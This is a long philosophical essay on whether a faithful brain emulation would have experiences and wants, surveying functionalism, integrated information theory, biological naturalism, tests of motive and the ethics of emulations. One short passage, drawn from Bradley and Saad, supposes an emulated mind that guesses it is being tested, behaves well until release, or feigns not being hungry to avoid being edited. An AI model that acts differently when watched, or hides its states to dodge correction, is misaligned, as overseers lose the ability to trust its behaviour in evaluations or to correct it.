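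Flipping the switch changes the colour the person sees when looking at the apple on the table, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours "dance". But the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the person notices no change, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers considers this even harder to accept than Joe's condition. The argument works just as well against a copy with no experience, since the person's experience of the apple would then go from vivid to faint and back.

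Chalmers admits that his argument doesn't rule out shifts in experience too small to notice. It also doesn't rule out that a much faster or slower copy would have different experiences, because the backup circuit must keep pace with the neurons around it. An emulation might well run at a different speed, but Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to matter when nothing else did.

### The premise that critics reject

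Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about her own experience or miss a large change in it. People with blindness denial seem to be a counterexample, since they insist they can see although they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

Others doubt that sound reasoning would help. Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that if the swapped circuit sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real difference. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing, and cites research in which people failed to notice changes in front of them. He also reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question, because if experience depends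 on biology, it would change as the chips went in, whatever the patient said.

Chalmers also needs a reason to trust Joe's claim to see bright red but not Robot's. Someone who doubts that Robot is conscious gives its claim no weight, and the same organisation produces Joe's claim. Joe has some experience, but that isn't obviously a reason to trust him, because the chips would make him say the same thing if he had none.

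Chalmers thinks nobody needs to run the switching experiment, since the subject would certainly report a constant red. He says this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the subject would give the same report even if the experienced colour had changed, so the report would not be evidence against the view that it changes.

His best reply is that the molecules in ordinary brains change constantly while the brain's organisation stays much the same, so if the material mattered, everyone's experiences might be changing all the time without their noticing. A defender of a biological theory can reasonably answer that a cell replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, while a chip replaces the cell itself. But the defender must then say which feature of the cell matters.

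Some critics think the surgery could never work. Seth cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what a neuron does depends too much on its chemistry for a chip to take over. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by passing through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, a protection a chip would not need.

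Chalmers would say that his principle doesn't apply to a chip that can't do the neuron's job, because such a chip doesn't preserve the organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and similar cells could be conscious. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that anyone could build a faithful emulation, and a weaker reason to think that such an emulation would feel nothing.

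### From silicon neurons to a program

Gradual replacement ends with a chip in place of each neuron. On an ordinary computer, processors instead calculate the next state of many simulated neurons in turn and store the results in memory.

Chalmers extends the argument by imagining that each neuron is replaced with a tiny person who does its job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organisation survives, even as marks on paper, the system still has the original experiences, although that person does not share them.

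This merging matters more for whole-brain emulation than the surgery does. Someone could accept that a brain of separate chips would be conscious but deny that a server would be, because they think merging the parts destroys the causal organisation that consciousness requires.

### Searle's water pipes

Searle discussed something close to emulation in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. According to what Searle called the brain simulator reply, a program that reproduced the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand Chinese.

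Searle answered by imagining that the man operates a system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, the water flows as the nerve signals would, and the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the neurons' pattern of firing but lacks whatever enables a brain to produce mental states.

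Searle's example is about understanding, but he took the same view of consciousness. The example's force depends on how absurd it seems that pipes could be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. He is right that this kind of intuition is poor evidence, but doubting it gives no reason to think the pipes are conscious.

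A related objection is that a simulation is not the real thing. As Seth puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." But a simulated calculator does produce real sums. Seth accepts that a simulation can be the real thing when the thing is itself a computation, so the weather comparison will persuade only people who already believe that consciousness is not a computation.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a more exact functionalist answer. It distinguishes a system that an observer merely interprets as a brain from one whose own physical states affect each other as the brain's states do. The second kind of system must also respond to interference as the brain would. For example, disturbing its counterpart of a visual circuit should have the same consequences as disturbing the original circuit. A giant table listing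 the right response to every possible input would match the brain's behaviour but fail this test.

Their standard is similar to the one that separates emulation from simulation, but it applies to the physical machine as well as the program. They conclude that if experience depends on this kind of organisation, anything organised that way has the experience, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that present computers qualify. Under their argument, critics must name what a particular emulation lacks, and the biological theories and integrated information theory each provide a candidate.

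### Letters that people see but cannot name

Block has long argued that experience involves more than function. Part of his case rests on an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People had the impression of seeing all the letters but could name only about four. When a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Since they didn't know beforehand which row it would be, their brains must have briefly held information about roughly nine letters.

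Block thinks people's impression is correct. They experience nearly all the letters but can hold only a few in the form that speech and reasoning require, so experience "overflows" access. If he is right, consciousness is not the same thing as the wide sharing of information, and global workspace theory is wrong on that point.

Defenders of the workspace reply that people see only a few letters clearly and have a vague sense that the rest are there. The tone, they say, then helps people retrieve a row that had been stored unconsciously. An experiment by Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider gives this reply some support. They put letter-like shapes among the items that people didn't have to report, and people still felt that they had seen only letters. Some of the apparent richness is therefore probably guesswork. Block could answer that people experienced the shapes but had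 no time to recognise them, and probably no report could settle the matter.

The dispute has limited bearing on emulation. The brief store of letters affects what people can report, so a faithful emulation would include it. Even if Block is right about overflow, a functionalist could say that experience depends on the organisation of this visual store rather than that of the workspace. Block needs a further claim about biology to deny that the emulation has the experience.

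Block's 2025 paper *Can only meat machines be conscious?* distinguishes a role from its realiser, the physical mechanism that carries the role out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when hit. Its realiser is whatever structure makes the thing break, which may differ between a teacup and a biscuit. On a computational theory, experience depends on roles alone. Block argues for taking seriously the alternative that it also depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out those roles in animals.

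A faithful emulation on a server would have all of Nora's roles but none of her biological realisers, so these views disagree about it. Nobody has observed a system that has one without the other, and every creature that people confidently consider conscious has both, so those cases can't show which of them matters. This is a good reason to be less confident in functionalism, but it gives us little reason to believe the biological theory until someone identifies the mechanism that experience requires.

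### Whether experience needs a living body

Seth proposes, more specifically, that the emulation would lack life. His biological naturalism is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be.

Seth begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. He thinks that a person's experience is the brain's current best guess about what is causing those signals. Some of these guesses are about the body's internal state, such as its temperature or energy supply, and serve mainly to keep the body within safe limits. That would explain why hunger and other feelings seem good or bad instead of just giving a person information about her body.

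Seth thinks a simulated body would not supply this, because the task of staying alive extends down to the individual cell. Like the thinkers who tie needs to self-maintenance, he stresses that cells rebuild themselves and computers do not. He uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things keep themselves in existence, to connect the upkeep of cells with the brain's predictions. If the connection is as close as he believes, the process that produces experience is inseparable from the living material that carries it out. Nora's emulation would calculate what her cells do without keeping anything alive.

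The account makes good sense of why feelings have so much to do with the body. But it doesn't show that a system regulating a simulated body has no feelings. A functionalist can agree that experience evolved to help animals survive and still think that experience depends on the regulation itself, however the system carries it out. Seth accepts that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

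Published commentaries on Seth's paper disagree with different parts of it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, also values the approach but notes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If an engineer could give a machine those properties, it might qualify as conscious without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further, arguing that anyone is very unlikely to set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness, given what scientists are learning about unusual bodies and about hybrids of living and engineered parts.

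Schwitzgebel also isn't convinced by biological naturalism. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes one version on which familiar kinds of computer can't reach some level of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. This version gives no reason to doubt that a faithful emulation has experiences, because the emulation has Nora's abilities by definition. To deny that it has experiences, a biological naturalist has to say that a system could do everything Nora's brain does and still lack them because it isn't alive. Seth is drawn to a view of this stronger kind.

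### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that Nora's emulation would lack her experiences, but for a reason unrelated to life. Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, starts from features he takes every experience to have, such as being a unified whole, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them too. He concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that can't be broken down into separate groups.

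The theory measures this with a quantity called *φₛ*. Roughly, a researcher finds the way of cutting the system in two that least reduces its power to affect itself, and *φₛ* is the amount of power lost. The larger the loss, the more integrated the system is. If some cut would cause no loss, *φₛ* is zero and the system is not a single whole. A set of parts with more integration than any overlapping set is called a "complex", and according to the theory only complexes have experiences. A second number, *Φ*, measures how much experience a complex has.

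Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this to a tiny computer that perfectly simulates another system, the target. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the two systems. The target has four units that switch one another on and off. The computer has 117 units, including a clock, registers that store the program and the data, and a component that combines them to find the target's next state. The computer needs eight updates to work out each of the target's steps, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states.

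| | Target system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Integration of the whole | one complex | *φₛ* = 0 |
| How it divides | does not divide | 24 small complexes |
| Amount of experience (*Φ*) | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The researchers also had the computer simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's own structure barely changed, because it reflects the clock and registers whatever program is running. Marshall and colleagues also report that grouping the computer's units into larger components doesn't restore the target's structure. They argue that the same design could be extended to simulate any system, however complicated, and the computer would still be causally fragmented.

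On this theory, an ordinary computer could run a perfect emulation of Nora yet contain only small fragments of experience, none of them hers. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch accept this consequence, as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan notes in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Neuromorphic chips might give a different result. They use physical circuits as artificial neurons, which signal to one another in parallel instead of waiting for a central processor. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious in the way people are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether real neuromorphic machines meet this condition, and propose modelling one to find out.

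Moving Nora's emulation from a server to a suitable neuromorphic machine could therefore switch its experience on, even though it would keep asking for tea in the same words. Shanahan uses gradual replacement to criticise the theory for this. Its defenders can accept that a brain of separate chips is conscious, but they have to say that experience disappears at some stage as the chips' work moves onto a shared processor. Anyone persuaded by Joe's case will find this just as hard to believe.

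Another criticism of IIT, the unfolding argument, concerns evidence. Some networks contain loops, so a unit's output eventually affects the unit itself. For any such network, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same outputs over a fixed period. IIT assigns experience to the network with loops and none to the one without, so no behavioural test could confirm the difference. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends IIT by pointing out that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that the network without loops would lack this check. That is a fair reason to test the theory on people first. But a theory can pass every test on people and still be wrong about machines, as defenders of IIT would say of functionalism.

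### What a direct test found

An experiment reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these theories against each other. The team included Chalmers and supporters of both theories, among them Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene.

According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the supporters and a neutral group agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. They recorded brain activity from 256 people using magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, or electrodes inside the skull. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* reports that each method had a separate group of participants. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like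 shapes, each shown for between half a second and a second and a half.

| | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while the picture is visible |
| Result | A strong response when the picture appeared, but no burst when it disappeared | No lasting synchrony of this kind |

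Equipment failure is unlikely to explain the missing burst, because other areas responded clearly when the picture disappeared. The team did not declare either theory refuted, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

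These results bear only indirectly on emulations. Marshall and colleagues say that confidence in applying IIT to machines depends on how well it does in healthy adults, so its failed prediction is a reason to be more cautious about what it implies for computers. But IIT also inspired a measure of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. This measure distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well, although proponents of other theories now claim to explain this too.

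No experiment of this kind could show whether experience depends on hardware, because a faithful emulation would reproduce the activity in both the front and back of Nora's brain whether or not it felt anything.

### What philosophers and AI researchers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers included a question about uploading. Just over a quarter of respondents thought that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would survive, and just over half thought that the person would die. These answers are about survival and don't show how many respondents thought an emulation would be conscious, although they are sometimes read that way, because someone could believe that the emulation would be conscious even though the original person had died.

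Two other questions in the survey are more relevant. About 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with support from about a third. Neither question mentioned emulations, though, and a philosopher who doubts that a chatbot could ever be conscious might make an exception for a copy of a human brain.

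Researchers who build AI seem more confident. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 70 per cent expected conscious AI by 2100. But they are experts in what machines can do, and the theories differ on what makes something conscious.

### One emulation on one machine

Suppose Nora's faithful emulation runs on ordinary servers, with a good simulated body, and says it would love a cup of tea. Every theory in the table is compatible with the same description of the emulation's behaviour and the program that produces it.

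| Theory | Does the emulation have experiences? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, if it runs the computations that matter | Finding that the relevant organisation isn't computational |
| Global workspace theory, if functionalism is true | Yes, and it feels the want for tea when the workspace shares it | Disabling the workspace |
| Higher-order theories, if functionalism is true | Yes, and it feels the want when a further state represents it | Disabling those further states |
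| Chalmers's principle | Yes, with the same experiences as Nora, if the servers preserve her brain's causal organisation | Finding that one processor doing the work of many neurons destroys that organisation |
| Searle's view | No, because it copies the pattern of brain activity without the brain's causal powers | A machine with the same causal powers as a brain |
| Block's biological theory | No, if experience needs biological mechanisms | Identifying those mechanisms and building them into the hardware |
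| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not | A machine that is in some relevant sense alive |
| Integrated information theory | None of Nora's, and only scraps in separate parts of the computer | Hardware with a causal structure like a brain's, possibly neuromorphic |

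## Self-awareness, and what an emulation's words and behaviour could show

Whichever theory is right, Nora's emulation would say that it is Nora, that it is thirsty and that it is conscious. To say this, it would need self-awareness, at least in the functional sense of being able to represent itself and its own states. Researchers could test for this ability, and for motives, because both affect what a system does, but experience is far harder to test for.

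### What an emulation would know about itself

Nora relies on knowledge of herself all day. She notices that she is too tired to drive, remembers snapping at her sister after skipping lunch, and recognises herself in a shop window. This self-knowledge affects what she does next, so a faithful emulation has to reproduce whatever in her brain produces it. It would keep track of its own states and remember Nora's past as its own.

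Linssen and Koene expect a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain to be self-aware, have a sense of identity and experience sensations. If the simulation is faithful, that is enough to infer self-awareness, but inferring sensations also requires something like functionalism to be true.

Some of the emulation's self-knowledge would be out of date. If Nora has a bad knee, her emulation would expect stairs to hurt, and it would be startled if it saw a stranger's face in a virtual mirror. It might believe it was still the biological Nora until someone told it otherwise. It could then revise its self-image, as people do after an amputation.

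A faithful emulation of a fly would have much less self-awareness. A fly keeps track of a few facts about itself, such as which way it is facing and whether it has eaten, and its emulation would have to do the same. But there is little sign that flies remember their lives as a series of events or have any idea of themselves as flies, so there may not be much more to copy. Today's fly models have even less self-awareness, since they have no hunger to track and cannot learn. None of this shows that flies feel nothing, since a newborn baby probably has little idea of itself either, and few people doubt that it can be in pain.

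### Why the claim to be conscious is weak evidence

Nora says that she is conscious, and something in her brain makes her say it. A faithful emulation reproduces that cause, so it will say the same whether or not it has experiences.

Bayes's rule shows how much its statement is worth:

*odds after hearing the claim = odds before × P(claim if it has experiences) / P(claim if it has none)*

Suppose someone thinks an emulation is as likely to have experiences as not. If the emulation is faithful, the chance that it will claim to be conscious is perhaps 99 per cent in both cases. Because the claim is equally likely either way, hearing it leaves the odds even.

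The meta-problem of consciousness, as David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why people say such things and why they find consciousness so puzzling. He thinks an account of what happens in the brain could in principle explain what people say, because speech is behaviour. If so, an emulation that felt nothing could still wonder why there is something it is like to be Nora.

The same reasoning applies to Nora's own claim, which has the same causes, so her words alone prove little. But people have another reason to believe her. She is the same kind of creature as they are, and each of them has experiences. The emulation resembles them in its organisation but not in its material, and the theories disagree about which of these matters.

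Anders Sandberg is more hopeful about questioning an emulation. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests that people will start to get "philosophically relevant information" once they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. He doubts that reasoning alone can settle the matter.

He has a point if nobody knows whether the model is faithful. Suppose a team builds an emulation purely from low-level facts about neurons, without training it on anything people have said about consciousness. If it starts talking about its inner life unprompted, the team learns that those facts are enough to produce such talk. Someone who thought a model without experience probably wouldn't talk this way might set the formula's two probabilities at 30 per cent without experience and 90 per cent with it. Even odds that the model has experience would then become three to one. A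 defender of the biological theory who expected the talk either way would learn only that the team had copied the brain well.

The emulation's reports would also help tell its states apart. If it said that its knee hurt and its head did not, that would be good evidence about which of its circuits were active. So if it feels anything, its reports are a good guide to what it feels.

### Asking whether it survived

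The same difficulty affects the question of survival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and 22 of the 46 invited responded. As a group, they thought whole-brain emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back.

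Asking the emulation would not settle their disagreement. It would remember lying down in the clinic and then waking up, and would naturally conclude that it had survived. But an emulation would have the same memory even if the scan had left the original Nora alive and unharmed.

### Does it stop working for food when it is full?

Motives are easier to investigate than experience because they make a difference to behaviour. One standard test, outcome devaluation, checks whether an animal does something for the sake of what it gets. A typical version has three stages:

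1. A rat learns that one lever produces food pellets and another produces sugar water.
2. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more.
3. The rat gets both levers back, but neither produces anything.

It is important that the levers deliver nothing in the last stage, because if pellets still arrived, the rat could discover during the test that it no longer liked them. Without pellets, it has to combine what it remembers about the lever with how it now regards pellets. The numbers in this table are invented to show how an experimenter would read the result.

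| | Presses a minute, pellet lever | Presses a minute, sugar-water lever |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meal of pellets | 10 | 10 |
| After it, if the rat presses to get the food | 3 | 10 |
| After it, if the rat presses from habit | 10 | 10 |
| After it, if the meal has made the rat sleepy | 3 | 3 |

Passing the test is good evidence of a want in the action-based sense, since the rat does what it has learned will bring the food and stops when the food loses its appeal. Failure is harder to interpret. Rats often fail after long training, when pressing has become a habit, though they still want food. An emulation might fail because its builders had frozen its energy signal, so no meal could fill it up. An experimenter could check for this by making the food unappealing in another way, such as following its taste with simulated nausea.

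Eon's fly couldn't take the test at all, because it can't learn what a lever does.

Passing the test doesn't show what produced the behaviour. A programmer could write a few lines of code that list which food each lever gives and skip any lever whose food is no longer wanted. That program would pass without any of the internal causes of a rat's behaviour.

### Costs and trade-offs

Another way to test a motive is to make each reward take more work than the last. An experimenter can require one press for the first food pellet, two for the next, then four, then eight, and note when the animal gives up. If it will press more times for a pellet when hungry than when full, hunger is affecting how hard it will work.

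What an emulation gives up to get something has to be a loss to the emulation itself. A virtual lever takes no effort to press unless the simulated muscles tire or pressing uses up time the emulation would rather spend on something else. Persistence can also have other causes. A fly model could press a lever forever because its programmer had rewarded pressing during training, and a person with a strong craving may give up a great deal to get something she will not enjoy.

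A failure to work for an outcome doesn't rule out a motive either. Betley and colleagues' mice avoided places where light activated their hunger neurons, but they didn't learn to press a lever to turn the light off. An experimenter who had used only the lever test might have concluded that the mice didn't mind the stimulation.

Trade-offs test two motives at once. Nora might walk across a cold room for tea, but not if her sister is about to ring. By varying the cold, her thirst and the timing of the call, an experimenter could work out how much each affects her choices. That would measure the relative strength of her wants, but it wouldn't show which ones it would be better for her to satisfy.

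Simple circuits can imitate a trade-off. Bitter tastes can stop Eon's fly from feeding on something sweet, as they might in a real fly, but this only takes an excitatory and an inhibitory pathway that affect the same motor neuron. A trade-off would be more impressive if it changed with the animal's needs and held across different actions. A thirsty emulation should walk further for water than for food, wait longer for it and put up with more cold to get it, and a hungry one should do the reverse.

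### Changing one internal state

All these tests depend on whether the same offer has a different effect when the animal's internal state changes. Researchers could control this experiment more tightly with an emulation than with any living animal. They could save the emulation's complete state, then run it twice from that state with the same inputs and the same random numbers, changing only the hunger signal between runs. Any difference between the runs would come from that change.

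Researchers can activate a mouse's AgRP neurons with light, but they can't return the mouse to the moment before and see what it would have done without the light, as they could with an emulation.

The researcher could also follow the change through the emulation neuron by neuron and compare it with recordings from living animals. If hunger reached the reward system by the same route in both, that would suggest the model reproduced the causes of wanting as well as the behaviour. This is the best of these tests for telling an emulation from a simulation, but it cannot show whether the emulation feels the hunger.

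A self-aware subject is harder to test because it may guess the test's purpose. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a human-like emulation called Emma who could work out that she was in a testing facility and behave well until her release. Nora's emulation might similarly pretend not to be hungry if it thought researchers would edit a greedy copy. Resetting it would erase its memory of earlier tests, but it could still become suspicious within a single run.

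### Linssen and Koene's tests of fidelity

Linssen and Koene propose a broad set of tests for judging how closely an emulation matches its original. Some measure how much each neuron fires, how its spikes are spaced, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults in the software. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too large, neurons can fire in unison when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the steps get smaller.

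Other tests come from psychology. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when a letter matches the one shown a set number of places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone adapts when the rule for sorting cards changes. Linssen and Koene also suggest mazes, language tests, tests of social understanding, questions about private memories, and exams in the person's field of work. The emulation's scores should match the original's, so a copy of Nora that was far better than her at mental arithmetic would fail that part.

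These tests are useful for detecting a poor copy. An emulation that didn't know the name of Nora's first cat, or that suddenly couldn't plan ahead, would clearly be missing something. But most of the examples measure skill, memory and self-control, and a copy could do well on all of them without ever wanting food. To test its motives, researchers would have to add tasks like the ones above, and compare how hard Nora and her emulation would work for food when hungry and when full.

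They would need to test how much Nora likes tea before scanning her brain. Sandberg expects the scan to destroy the original brain, so there would probably be no second chance. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation too, straight after the upload, before its new circumstances have had time to change it.

Even then, they call a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They also note that people disagree about which capacities give a being moral status, with candidates including consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity for self-motivated activity. An emulation could show the last two in tests while people still disputed whether it was conscious.

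### Sandberg's principle

Researchers who build an emulation will have to decide how to treat it before that dispute is settled. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as recommending that people "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as its original, and treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

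In practice, Sandberg told Live Science, this might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. A virtual painkiller would work properly only in a model that included the receptors it acts on and their effects. Leaving out pain would make the emulation less faithful, and Bradley and Saad point out that it could also harm the emulation by making it function badly.

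Following the principle can be expensive. Early scans might produce emulations with brain damage, and Sandberg thinks their makers would have a duty to look after them. BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could end up with many such "patients", who would use a lot of resources with no realistic prospect of a cure.

### Birch's categories

The philosopher Jonathan Birch also favours precaution, but he first sorts systems by the evidence for sentience, by which he means the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking "Is it sentient?" A system is a candidate if there is real reason to think it may be sentient, and an investigation priority if it doesn't yet meet that standard but deserves further study.

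This is useful because it allows people to act without a decisive test. In a review of the book that the précis summarises, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong include how to test for consciousness among the many things that nobody knows about it.

According to the blog post *The edge of sentience in AI*, Birch began to take sentient AI seriously when he learned that someone had put a version of OpenWorm's simulated nervous system into a Lego robot, which then behaved rather like a worm. He considers the living worm an investigation priority and not a sentience candidate, so a robot running a rough copy of its nervous system has no stronger claim to sentience. He is more concerned about what might follow, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* he imagines the project moving on to an "OpenFly" and an "OpenMouse". Mice are sentient, and he thinks people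 should take seriously the possibility that an emulation re-creating all the same computations would be too.

His reason concerns the computations as well as the behaviour, so it applies much more to a faithful emulation than to a model with trained legs.

### Bradley and Saad's case for delay

Bradley and Saad explore further problems with human emulations through the story of Emma. A company builds her in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of anyone in particular. It then spends millions of years of her subjective time making her useful and safe. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this could wrong her: creating her for such a purpose, destroying unwanted versions, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her work, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say.

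Testing an emulation's motives could involve several of these wrongs. Someone has to make an emulation hungry to find out how hard it will work for food. The company lies to Emma to find out what she does when she thinks nobody is watching. The experiment with two runs from one saved state requires an extra copy, which the researcher will probably delete afterwards.

The company might try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that people can't generally cancel a wrong this way, and that pleasure for a later copy doesn't benefit a copy the company has already deleted.

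The company might instead shape Emma's wants so that she is happy to serve. But it would have to produce those wants through the same long process that she might object to, because it can't install them at the start. Her later agreement wouldn't count as consent to that process. For the same reason, an emulation's sincere statement that it wants to work wouldn't show that its makers had treated it well.

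Bradley and Saad argue for delaying such systems until people have solved these problems, though they do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible. In their story, the science of consciousness strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would have experiences, which makes the case against the company easier to make. Their general standard is much lower, since they hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a "non-negligible probability" that it has interests of its own. A faithful human emulation would meet that standard unless someone could almost rule out functionalism.

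### Very crude models

A standard this low could burden research on models that almost certainly feel nothing. Simulating each of the 106 cell types in Shiu and colleagues' feeding screen 30 times would start and delete 3,180 virtual flies. If each run needed an ethics review, the work would stop. That would also be bad for animals, because some researchers hope that virtual animals will eventually replace living ones in laboratories.

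Sandberg recalls turning off his computer one evening and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He thought the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

One way to separate these cases is to multiply three probabilities: that the original animal has feelings, that the right organisation is enough for feelings on a computer, and that the model has that organisation. The figures below are only illustrative.

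| | Faithful human emulation | Faithful fly emulation | Wiring-only fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original has feelings | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| The right organisation is enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model has that organisation | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| The model has feelings | 45% | 9% | 0.1% |

Someone who rejects these numbers can substitute others, but the wiring-only model will usually come out far below the faithful one because it leaves so much out. Sandberg's principle would ignore this difference if it were applied to every model that people call an emulation. Birch's categories allow for it, since a crude model of a sentient animal may belong in neither of the two groups that warrant attention.

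If someone ran a million copies of the fly model, the chance that they had feelings would still be 0.1 per cent, because the copies are alike and either all of them feel something or none do. But if they did have feelings, far more would be at stake than with a single copy.

The third probability should rise as builders add lasting hunger, learning and responses to injury. A laboratory could reasonably run today's fly model without special permission but agree in advance to review the work when it adds any of these. In the meantime, some precautions take almost no effort, such as not leaving a model's bitter-sensing neurons switched on overnight.
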